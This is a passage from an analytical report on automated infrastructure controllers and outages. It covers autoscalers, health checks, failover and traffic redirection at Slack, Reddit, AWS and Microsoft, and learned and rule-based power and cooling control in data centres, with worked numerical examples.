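Scaling down played a clearer but quite different part in a 48-minute outage at Slack eight months earlier. Slack's *A Terrible, Horrible, No-Good, Very Bad Day at Slack* traces the outage to a brief database problem at about 8:30 that morning. Web servers waited longer for the database, which tied up more of their capacity, so the autoscaler increased their number by 75 percent, to the most Slack had ever run. (Slack's *All Hands on Deck*, on how staff handled the incident, gives 80 percent.)

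Each of Slack's load balancers had a fixed number of slots for the web servers it could send requests to. There were now slightly more servers than slots, which was harmless in itself because the servers in the slots had ample capacity. A separate program updated the slots as servers were added and removed, but a bug made it look for a free slot for each new server before it released the slots of servers that had been removed. Because every slot was full, it found none and exited without changing anything.

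Over the next eight hours the autoscaler added and removed servers as usual, but the load balancers' server lists barely changed. By the afternoon, most load balancers could reach only the minority of servers that had been running since the morning. At the end of the American working day, traffic fell and the autoscaler began to scale down. It removes older servers first, and those were the ones the load balancers could still reach.

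An autoscaler could remove needed servers because average utilisation can hide an overload. Suppose 100 servers average 40 percent utilisation, which is the target, but only 45 are reachable. Those 45 run at 89 percent and the rest are idle. Traffic falls by a fifth, so the autoscaler removes the 20 oldest servers, which would keep the average at 40 percent if the remaining 80 shared the work. But all 20 were reachable, so the 25 reachable servers that remain receive 128 percent of the work they can handle. With those 25 at full load and 55 idle, the average is 31 percent, and a rule that used only this average would remove 17 more of the oldest servers.

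Slack doesn't report that last step, and its own autoscaler also reacted to saturated servers. It does report that an engineer added web servers by hand, which unusually didn't help because the new servers weren't on the load balancers' lists. Staff fixed the outage by restarting the load balancers, which rebuilt the lists. Slack had an alert for this situation, but the alert was broken and nobody had noticed.

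Slack says the evening scale-down triggered the outage, which seems accurate, but the cause was the bug. If the lists had been accurate, the same removals would have been routine, and the obvious repair is to make the program work as its designers intended. By the test used here, the outage was therefore mainly the result of a coding error, not a proxy failure. The autoscaler helped create the conditions for it, first by filling the slots and then by steadily replacing servers on the lists with servers that weren't on them. If traffic had stayed high that evening, the outage would probably have happened later.

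### Using several signals

An autoscaler that uses several measurements needs a rule for when they imply different numbers of servers. Kubernetes calculates a number from each measurement and uses the largest, which in the example above would mean 60 servers instead of 10. If one measurement is missing and the others imply fewer servers, it removes none. Similarly, AWS adds servers if any target-tracking policy calls for more and removes them only if all the policies call for fewer.

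In January 2021, Slack's autoscaler removed servers even though it tracked both processor use and thread use. Slack doesn't explain how it combined the two signals. In the simple model, processor use falls only after the threads have run out, so a rule that chose the larger of the two recommended server counts would never have scaled down.

Averaging may explain the removals. Suppose that only 6 of the 30 servers are stuck on the slow network. Average processor use is then 65 percent, which gives a target of 26 servers, and average thread use is 44 percent, which gives 27. Even if the autoscaler uses the larger target, it removes three servers. Another possible explanation is a mixture of policy types. AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* warns that a step policy, which adds or removes set amounts when an alarm goes off, can remove servers before a target-tracking policy is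 ready to.

Taking the largest answer also means that one falsely high reading is enough to add servers. At best the extra servers waste money, but they can also overload the system that sets them up, as happened with Slack's 1,200 servers.

### Minimum sizes and forecasts

A minimum size is the number of servers below which the autoscaler can't go, whatever its readings. With a minimum of 25, the processor rule in the example would have stopped at 25 servers instead of 10. But demand varies over the day. Williams says in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* that the site's traffic at night is about half its daytime level. With a minimum of 25, a service that needs 30 servers by day and 15 at night would pay for ten extra servers every night. A minimum of 15 would avoid that expense but give the service little protection at noon.

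Netflix's engineers avoid this problem by temporarily raising the minimum number of servers. *How Netflix Shapes our Fleet for Efficiency and Reliability*, by Lynch and C, gives the example of raising a service from 25 servers to 300 before a popular show or event. The talk's slides (Netflix, 2025) show staff raising the minimum, waiting for the traffic to arrive, and then releasing the minimum so that the group can shrink. Lynch and C admit that this can leave a service with far more capacity than it needs, and it also relies on knowing when the surge will come. Slack's staff did something similar for the network hubs, setting a reminder to ask AWS to enlarge them at the end of the next holiday season.

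AWS offers predictive scaling, which uses machine-learning models to forecast demand and adjust the number of servers. AWS's *How predictive scaling works* explains that it adds servers when the forecast rises but doesn't remove them when the forecast falls. A forecast that is too low therefore can't remove servers by itself, although one that is too high costs money. This restriction is sensible, but predictive scaling would not necessarily have helped Slack, because a forecast based on the quiet weeks before 4 January might well have been too low.

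### Limits on how fast servers can go

By default, Kubernetes can cut a group to its minimum in a single step after a five-minute wait. Operators can instead limit it to removing, say, 10 percent of the servers per minute. The cut from 30 servers to 10 would then take eight minutes, which gives staff some time to notice and switch off scale-down, as Slack's staff did. The limit also leaves a few more servers idle each evening. It would only have delayed the May outage, because a slower scale-down still removes the oldest servers first.

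Reddit's outage on 11 August 2016 showed the value of limiting an autoscaler. According to Williams, engineers had turned the autoscaler off while moving the register in which each server records that it is running, but a configuration tool turned it back on. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, where servers that had already moved to the new one looked dead, so it terminated about a third of Reddit's servers. This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's own post, quoted in BYU's summary of the incident, *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

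Some of those machines were caches, and losing their contents overloaded the databases behind them. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and did not run normally until three hours after the outage began.

This case meets the test for a proxy failure more clearly than Slack's May outage. The autoscaler correctly followed a false reading from elsewhere, and the harm spread to a dependency. Reddit's planned replacement would not act on a large share of the servers at once, and it would check whether the program on each server was working instead of relying on the register. The drawback of limiting how many servers it can act on is that someone has to approve the replacements when a third of the servers really have failed.

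Slack's January outage suggests limiting how fast autoscalers add servers, as well as how fast they remove them. A cap would have protected the provisioning service, but it would also slow the response to a real surge, when speed matters. Lynch and C say that one critical Netflix service now recovers from a tenfold spike in three to four minutes, down from 8 to 15. Slack chose to strengthen the provisioning service. It had raised the open-file limit by the time of its root cause analysis, and promised more provisioning workers by February 2021 and load tests by April. It also promised to review the rate of scaling and the metrics behind it.

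### Panic mode and time limits

Slack credits its recovery partly to panic mode, a load balancer setting for when many servers fail their health checks at once. In January, many checks were failing because of the network rather than the servers. *Panic threshold* describes the feature in Envoy, the load-balancing software that Slack had been planning to adopt after the May outage. By default, Envoy ignores server health when fewer than half of the servers are available. Operators choose whether it then sends traffic to every server or to none.

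If 100 servers are running at 60 percent utilisation and only 40 pass their checks, sending all traffic to those 40 would load them to 150 percent, and they would probably fail too. Sharing the traffic among all 100 keeps each at 60 percent. If the checks were wrong, every request can succeed. If the other 60 servers really are broken, about 60 percent of requests fail at the first attempt, though some of those can succeed on retry. Sending traffic to none of the servers gives an overloaded service a chance to recover, but every user gets an error in the meantime. Envoy's documentation recommends this only for services that tend to fail completely rather than partly.

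None of this frees the threads that are stuck waiting. Slack found that 1 percent of requests were using about 40 percent of server time, so these requests took on average roughly 66 times as long as the others. It therefore planned to test a shorter time limit for requests and a different cap on how many a server handles at once. A shorter limit would have released threads sooner and might have kept the web servers working for longer, but on ordinary days it would also cut off some slow requests that would otherwise have finished.

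## Incident reports: health checks and traffic redirection

Slack's autoscaler removed servers because their processors looked idle. Health checks and failover take servers out of service when they seem to have stopped answering, and can do so within seconds without switching a machine off. They contributed to two very large outages, at AWS in October 2025 and at Microsoft in November 2026. Both outages began with ordinary software faults, and only some of what followed was proxy failure, so each stage has to be judged separately. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which describe automation that follows fixed rules.

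### An empty address record at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so software keeps them up to date. One program, the Planner, monitors the health and capacity of DynamoDB's load balancers and writes plans that list which ones to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each runs independently in its own availability zone, a separate group of data centres within the region.

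Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor in Northern Virginia was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then began deleting very old ones. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its own old one, because its initial check, though correct at the time, was now out of date. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

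Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am.

The clean-up followed its rule, since the plan it deleted was many generations old. The designers had meant to stop an old plan from replacing a newer one, but the code did not ensure this, so this stage was a coding error rather than a proxy failure. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans, changes that make the code match the design.

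### Leases that expired before AWS could renew them

The damage continued after DynamoDB recovered. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, called instances, that run on physical servers. To track each server's state, a management program keeps a time-limited record called a lease. The program must complete a check on the server every few minutes to keep the lease, and the check needs DynamoDB. During the two and a half hours without DynamoDB, leases gradually ran out. Instances already running carried on normally, but EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who asked for new instances got errors.

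When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and the timeouts added new attempts to the queue, a failure AWS calls congestive collapse.

The overlong queue that Isaacs and colleagues modelled got stuck in a similar way. Letting in less work at a time can break the loop. As a made-up example, suppose the program can complete 100 leases per second and an attempt expires after 60 seconds. If 60,000 servers wait at once, most attempts expire before their turn, but if engineers let in 5,000 at a time, all 60,000 have leases after ten minutes.

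AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several steps before finding one that worked. At 4:14 am they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease.

This was a metastable failure, since the overload lasted three hours after its trigger had gone. It was less clearly a proxy failure, and it seems better not to count this stage as one. The program retried as designed, and the retries did harm. But its measurement was accurate and matched the goal, because a server recorded as having no lease had none, and the operators wanted it to have one. The program had more work than it could finish in time.

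### Health checks that failed on healthy machines

Once instances could start again, another program had to send them their network settings while working through hours of delayed changes. By 6:21 am it was falling behind, so new instances started but could not communicate.

AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads connections across customers' servers. A separate system runs health checks on the balancer's own machines, called nodes, and on the servers behind them, and removes from DNS any that fail. According to AWS, this system brought new instances into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy. The system kept removing nodes and servers from DNS after failed checks and restoring them when later checks succeeded.

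The constant changes gave the health-check system more work and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover away from whole availability zones. A load balancer that worked across several zones could lose healthy capacity this way, and its users got connection errors if the remaining capacity could not carry the load.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy nodes and servers to service. They switched it back on at 2:09 pm, after EC2 had recovered.

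This stage meets the test for a proxy failure. The system treated a failed check as a sign of a broken machine, so failover, responding as designed, took working capacity away from users. The health-check system caused its own false readings by using new instances too early. This might be a coding error instead, but AWS does not describe it as one, and the remedy it announced limits what failover can do rather than correcting the check.

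Switching failover off also worked as a rough experiment. The original cause, slow delivery of network settings, lasted until 10:36 am, but AWS says that switching failover off at 9:36 am resolved the connection errors. This is better evidence of the controller's contribution than Slack's reports provide. It would be stronger if AWS had published the error rates, especially because AWS also reports in its summary that the increased errors ended at 2:09 pm.

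### How the removals spread

Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand, had mostly recovered from the DynamoDB outage by 6:00 am. From 7:04 am, instances that Lambda's internal systems needed were terminated because of failed load-balancer health checks. Lambda could not easily replace them because EC2 still had trouble starting new ones. Staff slowed work that no user was waiting for, to free capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 am and finished its backlog at 2:15 pm.

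In their guidance, Haken had warned about health checks that cause working machines to be replaced. The danger was worse here because terminating an instance took only a command, while replacing it depended on systems that were already failing.

Amazon Connect, which runs call centres, depended on both Lambda and the load balancers. From 7:04 am until 1:20 pm, people calling its customers could hear a busy tone, an error message or silence. The service that issues temporary security credentials had recovered at 1:19 am but failed again from 8:31 to 9:59 am. AWS attributes this second failure to the health-check failures.

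Some customers of Redshift, a database service for analysing large amounts of data, waited much longer. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire, software automatically replaces the machine. EC2 could not supply new machines, so the replacements stalled and groups of machines stayed in a "modifying" state, unable to process queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 am, but new machines did not start arriving until 2:46 pm. AWS finished restoring the affected groups at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered.

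Redshift's replacement rule looks like another proxy failure. Expired credentials may well be a good sign of a faulty machine normally, but here they expired during a wider fault, and trying to replace the machines made the databases unavailable. AWS does not say how well the machines would have worked with expired credentials, so leaving them in place might not have helped every customer.

AWS's support site had the opposite problem, because it treated a faulty system as working. The site moved to another region as designed. It was also designed to bypass a system holding account data if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. The broken servers in Google's sinkholing example also passed as working because they responded.

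### What "velocity control" would limit

AWS promised to add a "velocity control mechanism" to its load balancers. It would limit the amount of capacity one balancer can remove when failed health checks cause failover between zones, although the name suggests a limit on speed. AWS's short description gives no figure for the limit.

Suppose a load balancer has 30 nodes, 10 in each of three zones, and health checks fail in two zones. The balancer removes both zones unless a limit stops it from removing more than 10 nodes, in which case it removes only one. The table shows what happens to users' first attempts if the checks are wrong and if the two zones really are down.

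| Load before the fault | State of the two zones | No limit | Limit of 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Healthy | 10 nodes at 180%; at most 56% of requests succeed | 20 nodes at 90%; all succeed |
| 60% | Down | 10 nodes at 180%; at most 56% succeed | Half succeed |
| 30% | Healthy | 10 nodes at 90%; all succeed | 20 nodes at 45%; all succeed |
| 30% | Down | 10 nodes at 90%; all succeed | Half succeed |

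The limit is most useful when the service is busy and the health checks are wrong. If the zones really are down at a busy time, the limit does little harm, because the last ten nodes could not have carried all the traffic. It may even help by keeping those nodes from becoming overloaded and crashing. The limit does most harm on a quiet night, when it keeps sending half the requests to failed nodes even though the healthy ones could handle them all.

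A fixed limit is therefore cruder than a rule that removes machines only while the others can carry the load. But that rule would need an estimate of how much load the others can carry. The estimate is another proxy, and Microsoft's outage shows how it can be wrong. AWS's limit also applies to each balancer separately, so thousands of balancers acting on the same bad checks could still remove a lot of capacity. AWS's limit would prevent some removals, whereas panic mode returns machines to use after too many have failed their checks.

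### Microsoft 365: routine conditions and a hidden defect

Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 mainly affected Exchange Online, its email service. Users reach it through gateway servers, which accept connections and pass them on. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that many of its services can switch between them when something fails.

At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused connection timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service. Failover automatically moved Teams to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which draws on Microsoft's final report and internal memos. There were no visible problems for another 15 hours.

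Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was also out of service. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes a statement by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published four days later, instead attributes the reduction to planned maintenance. If that is right, staff could perhaps have postponed some of the work when Teams traffic arrived. According to both accounts, however, the missing capacity would have been harmless without the defect.

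The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written specifically for these gateway servers and started to release in July. The fix caused lock contention. A lock lets only one thread at a time use a piece of shared data, and contention occurs when many threads are waiting for the same lock. The contention was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines, so the fix passed. It then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble.

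A simplified example with invented figures shows how a server with more cores can be easier to overload. Suppose each new connection holds the lock for 10 microseconds, so that a server can accept at most 100,000 connections per second, however many cores it has. Operators send each server 2,000 connections per second per core. A 24-core test machine gets 48,000, well within the limit, and a 48-core machine gets 96,000, just within it. When 14 percent of the servers are unavailable, each of the others gets about 16 percent more connections. The 48-core machine now gets roughly 112,000 per second, and connections build up until it stops responding. Operators who judged headroom by the number of cores would have expected the larger machine to handle the extra load better.

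The outage began at 16:20 UTC, as North American traffic neared its daily peak. Servers on the gateway started to freeze, and Microsoft's traffic management system sent their connections to servers that were still responding, which triggered the same defect in more of those servers. In less than two hours, over 80 percent had stopped responding. Lamanna's statement gives that figure for the gateway's servers generally, while IBTimes UK gives it for North America.

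### Which parts of the Microsoft outage were proxy failures

The Teams failover is at most a weak example. It responded to real timeouts and gave Teams users a working route. The harm came later, on a gateway that Teams shared with another service. But Microsoft says this combination of load and capacity was within normal limits, so without the defect the failover would probably have been harmless.

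The July defect was a coding error in the servers themselves, not in a controller.

The redirection of traffic away from frozen servers is a much clearer proxy failure. Unlike in the AWS case, the readings were correct, since the frozen servers were not answering. The redirection worked as designed, and it would have been the right response if the fault had been confined to those servers. But all the servers that received the traffic had the same defect, so the extra load spread the harm by bringing them closer to freezing.

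Redirection probably turned a partial failure into a nearly complete one in North America. It did not cause the outage by itself, because some servers might have frozen at the peak anyway, and their users would have got errors. Nobody outside Microsoft can estimate how many servers would have survived without redirection.

Failover also helped Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, which moved to the other gateway and recovered earlier, although features that needed Exchange Online still had problems. Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's preliminary report. Email users had to wait longer as a result, but the restriction may have kept the other gateway from being overloaded.

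Microsoft has ruled out AI as a cause. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an early post in which the company called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's later review also excluded AI tools. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's account, but the mechanism it describes can be explained without AI. According to IBTimes UK, the company now plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse system health data.

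### Why recovery took most of a day

El Cronista reports that Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that the problem was a shortage of servers and not a surge in traffic. The two are easy to confuse because redirection raises the load on each surviving server, and a graph of that load looks much the same whether the extra connections come from new users or from a failed server. A Microsoft executive later wrote that diagnostic data had been scattered across several tracking systems.

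Servers that staff restarted froze again almost at once, because users' programs were still trying to connect. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery tools for a failure this broad. Its usual tools for undoing changes did not help much, because this change was months old.

Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a repair, restart it again and return it. They did this in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region's servers at a time. The size of the group matters because waiting traffic goes to whichever servers are available. If a region normally needs 1,000 servers and only 50 come back, each receives 20 times its usual load, but if 500 come back, each receives twice as much as usual.

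The repair began reaching servers at 7:20 UTC on 13 November. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) says the impact ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours after it began. By then, the outage had disrupted hospitals, courts and government offices in several countries. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) counts more than 7.7 million user reports in the first 60 hours on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services. Reports peaked at around 9 am on Friday in both Japan and the UK, as people started work.

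### Barriers between groups of servers

A failure in North America stopped email in Japan, which the gateway's design should have prevented. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of groups of servers, called capacity units, and arranges these into regions. Barriers between the groups, called bulkheads, are supposed to keep a failure within one group.

Lamanna said that the bulkheads did not stop the cascade because of "a separate issue", which he did not describe. According to IBTimes UK's account of the final report, the traffic system sent connections to other parts of the world once North American capacity was exhausted. This explains how the failure spread between regions, but not why the bulkheads did not stop it.

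The other regions had the same defect, but they had run with it for months, and it was after 1 am in Japan when the outage began. If the barriers had held, the outage would probably have stayed mostly in North America. Regions where it was night also had the defect, but their idle capacity may have made them look like a safe place to send traffic.

In response, Microsoft plans to change how it distributes traffic, partition the gateway's capacity, alter how Teams responds to failures and shrink its failure zones (parts of a system that can fail without taking the rest down), according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026). IBTimes UK also reports work on load shedding and faster recovery, under an internal programme that Microsoft calls "Code Red".

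Smaller zones limit the damage when one fails. If a service has two equal zones, redirection doubles the load on the other. With ten equal zones, each of the other nine receives only 11 percent more. If operators forbid redirection between the ten zones, a tenth of users lose the service and the rest are unaffected.

The disadvantage is that an isolated zone can't use other zones' spare capacity. Suppose a service has 10,000 requests in progress on average and they arrive independently. The standard deviation is then the square root of 10,000, or 100, so a margin of three standard deviations requires room for 10,300 requests. If operators split the service into 100 zones with an average of 100 requests each, the standard deviation in each zone is 10 and each needs room for 130, or 13,000 in total. Isolating whole regions requires even more capacity, because each region has to meet its own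 daytime peak while servers elsewhere stand idle.

Separating zones also does not protect against faults in the data or code they share. AWS ran its three Enactors in different availability zones so that they would not lose power or network together, but all three worked on the same set of plans, and one could delete a plan that another had just applied. Microsoft's regions had separate hardware but ran the same defective code. Releasing software to one zone at a time is meant to expose defects before they reach every zone. Microsoft released the July change gradually, over several weeks, but the defect appeared only under a combination of conditions that did not arise until November.

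Another of Microsoft's aims could weaken that protection. Jason Henderson, who runs the division responsible, wants urgent security fixes to be safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detection, according to IBTimes UK. In a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. Speed matters when attackers are exploiting a flaw, but an hour leaves little time to notice a new defect before it reaches every server.

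### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Microsoft had experienced a milder form of the problem a year earlier, about a week after the AWS outage. Azure Front Door delivers websites and other online content through servers around the world, which Microsoft calls nodes. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a software bug let a mistaken configuration change past Microsoft's protective checks. Many nodes could not load the configuration properly and dropped out of the pool.

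Traffic then fell unevenly on the remaining nodes, and service worsened even in regions that the bad configuration had not reached. Microsoft blocked further configuration changes, returned to the last version known to work and brought nodes back slowly to avoid overloading them. The outage lasted about eight hours.

A bad configuration and a coding error started the outage, so it did not begin as a proxy failure. Taking broken nodes out of the pool was also reasonable. Healthy regions were harmed because of where their traffic went, and this part resembles the redirection of November 2026. But Microsoft's early account gives no figures for the imbalance and does not describe overloaded nodes failing one after another, so it is weaker evidence of a cascade.

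### Isolated faults and shared faults

The health checks at AWS and the traffic systems at Microsoft followed much the same rule, which was to treat a machine that did not respond as broken and send its work elsewhere. This works well for isolated faults. Disks fail and cables break every day in a large data centre, and users seldom notice. Lamanna says that Microsoft's redirection happens often and normally makes the service resilient.

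The rule does harm when machines stop responding for a shared reason, such as network settings that arrive late or a defect in every server. Redirecting the work then leaves fewer machines to do it and doesn't fix the cause. People can misread a lack of response in a similar way. Kehoe found that complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level during the Microsoft outage, probably because Gmail users' emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed Gmail.

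The number of machines that fail together can suggest whether they share a fault. Suppose each of 100 servers is out of action 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. One or two will often be down at once, but the chance of finding ten or more down together is only about one in 13 million. Ten simultaneous failures therefore almost certainly have a common cause, and a controller that counts them can stop and call an engineer. AWS's planned limit on how much a balancer can remove at once guards against a shared fault without diagnosing it.

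Counting alone is not enough to choose the right response, however. If a power cut takes out a whole zone, its servers fail for a shared reason, but moving their traffic to another zone with spare capacity is still correct. The right response depends on whether the machines receiving the work have the same fault or would develop it under the extra load. A health check on those machines doesn't show this, as Microsoft's remaining servers were healthy until the traffic reached them.

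Learned controllers would not necessarily do better. Records of ordinary operation contain many isolated faults and very few shared ones, so a controller trained on them would probably learn to redirect traffic too. An AI agent might look for what the failed machines have in common before redirecting any traffic, as an engineer would, but it would have to be quick. Microsoft's engineers needed three hours to work out that they were short of servers, and most of the servers had frozen in less than two hours.

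## Power and cooling: field trials and incident reports

Nearly all the servers in the outages described so far had power and cooling. Controllers manage both, and a fault in either can stop thousands of servers at once, whatever software they run. Engineers have tested energy-saving controllers, some of them built with machine learning, on real equipment and in simulations. Most of the publicly reported incidents, however, involve hand-written logic that protects a site from electrical faults.

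### What operators try to save

A common measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1. PUE is a proxy for efficient computing, and it can improve while the site wastes more electricity. Suppose the servers draw 1,000 kilowatts, including 50 for their internal fans, and cooling and other equipment draws 200. PUE is then 1.20. If the operators let the air get warmer, cooling might draw 40 kilowatts less while the servers' fans speed up and draw 50 more. The site now uses 1,210 kilowatts instead of 1,200 for the same work, but PUE falls to 1.15 because the fans count as computing equipment.

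*No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) explains that average power determines the electricity bill, while peak power determines how much power-delivery and cooling equipment a site needs. A site can briefly exceed a limit set by its cooling, because heat takes time to build up. Temperature is usually treated as a limit too, because cooling a room more than the servers need wastes energy.

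Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so more computing needs more cooling, which needs more electricity. Faults can also spread between the power supply, cooling equipment and servers. At the cloud company Nebius, a short circuit in the cables supplying cooling equipment triggered protection in the backup battery system. A breaker opened and briefly cut power to some of the servers, which then all restarted at once.

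### Learned control of a cooling plant

Many large buildings circulate chilled water to absorb heat from the air. A central plant releases that heat outdoors through cooling towers. When the outside air isn't cool enough, the plant also uses chillers, which work like very large refrigerators. Engineers normally write rules for when to switch on each machine and what its target temperature should be.

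Google and its AI company DeepMind first applied learned control to Google's own data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to adapt the method for two other sites. The method cut the plant's energy use by about 9 percent at a university and 13 percent at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These sites were harder to control than Google's because demand changed with the number of people inside and each plant had several chillers.

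Every five minutes, the controller received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, which alone would favour switching everything off. The researchers therefore added every other requirement as a limit, much as Khilji and colleagues recommend for autoscalers.

At each step, the controller sampled 100,000 combinations of settings within fixed ranges. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and how far it would push 24 limited readings. The controller then kept only the combinations that satisfied this condition for every upper limit, with the equivalent for lower limits:

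predicted reading + caution × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay below 8°C and the networks predict 7.4°C, with a disagreement of 0.4°C. The controller multiplies the disagreement by the caution setting and adds the result to the prediction, so the combination passes at a setting of 1 (7.8°C) but is rejected at 2 (8.2°C). From the combinations that passed, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it instead favoured combinations on which the networks disagreed, to learn from the results. It retrained daily on the new data.

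The system also had safeguards outside the learned part. The plant's existing software checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller reverted to the old rules whenever it had no safe action available.

Luo and colleagues report that they could enforce a limit on a setting, but a limit on a future temperature held only if the networks predicted that temperature correctly. They accepted small violations and sometimes adjusted the controller by hand. They found it very hard to set a penalty for each violation instead. They also had to work with scarce, noisy data and with equipment whose effects appeared at different speeds.

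The method faces a version of regressional Goodhart. The lowest of 100,000 energy predictions is probably too low, and the combinations most likely to break a temperature limit unnoticed are those whose predicted temperatures are too low. Penalising combinations on which the networks disagree corrects some of this, but networks trained on the same records can agree and still be wrong about conditions missing from those records.

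The researchers compared the two controllers fairly carefully, alternating them daily so that both faced similar weather. However, Trane supplied the rules used for comparison and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, so the savings still need an independent check. The 2026 survey describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might instead have used predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's was reinforcement learning. The distinction seems small in any case, because their own controller also chooses actions by forecasting their results.

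Meta's more recent pilot did take place in data centres. Meta trained its controller in a simulator, which avoided the experiments on live equipment that Luo and colleagues' controller needed.

Returning control to the old rules makes a field trial safer, but the trial then provides little evidence about how a learned controller would behave in an emergency. An energy-saving controller could also make an emergency worse by keeping the room warmer beforehand. Suppose that servers shut down at 40°C and that the air warms by 2°C per minute once cooling stops. Staff have nine minutes to react if the room starts at 22°C, but only six and a half if it starts at 27°C. If the limit allows 27°C and a warmer room uses less energy, the controller will tend to keep the room near 27°C in normal operation.

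### Power managers that work against each other

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated five types of commercially available power controller, all with hand-written rules. An efficiency controller slowed a server's processor when it had little work. Three others capped power, one for a single server, one for an enclosure of several servers, and one for a larger group. The fifth moved virtual machines onto fewer servers and switched off the empty ones.

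The efficiency controller and the server's power cap both set the processor's speed. If a busy server exceeds its power budget, the cap slows the processor down. The server then needs a larger share of its processor time to do the same work, so the efficiency controller speeds the processor up again. In the simulation, the efficiency controller acted five times as often as the cap, so if the two were independent, such a server could spend most of its time over budget.

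Moving virtual machines can also contribute to a feedback loop. A slowed server may be unable to keep up with demand, but its measured utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so the measurement leaves out the unmet demand. The controller that packs virtual machines together may therefore treat the server as having spare capacity, add more virtual machines and push it further over its power budget.

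The simulation used workload records from 180 servers at nine organisations. On one type of server, coordinated controllers cut power use by 64 percent compared with no power management, with a 3 percent performance loss and 5 percent budget violations. With uncoordinated controllers, the performance loss was 12 percent and budget violations were 7 percent.

These differences probably understate the danger. The simulation discarded any work that a server could not do immediately, so it had no queues or retries, which kept overloads going in the models of metastable failure. Most of the recorded servers were also lightly used, which left less chance of overload. The researchers then ran the efficiency controller and the power cap without coordination on one real server in the laboratory. Under sustained heavy load, the server overheated and its thermal protection took over. This is a real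 counterpart to Ford's hypothetical pair of controllers, and it meets the test for a proxy failure because each controller followed its own reading as designed.

The remedy was to let only one controller set the processor's speed. When a server exceeds its power budget, the power-capping controller raises the efficiency controller's utilisation target, for example from 75 to 90 percent, and the efficiency controller slows the processor to reach it. This requires few changes, but each supplier has to let other companies' software adjust its controller.

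Similar conflicts appear in later work. According to *Dynamo*, a description of Facebook's power management system, most earlier research controlled single servers or small groups rather than coordinating a whole data centre. *CloudPowerCap* examines conflicts between power caps and the software that allocates virtual machines. If a server has reserved 80 percent of its full processing capacity for its virtual machines and a cap cuts its capacity to 70 percent, it can't supply everything it has reserved, even though both controllers are working as designed.

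### Why data centres left the grid in Virginia

Protection logic is designed to guard a site, not to minimise energy use; switching a data centre to its diesel generators, for example, saves no energy. But like an energy-saving controller, it acts automatically on a proxy, so incidents that involve it can show how a sensible local response affects a shared dependency. They can't show how often an energy-saving controller would cause the same kind of harm.

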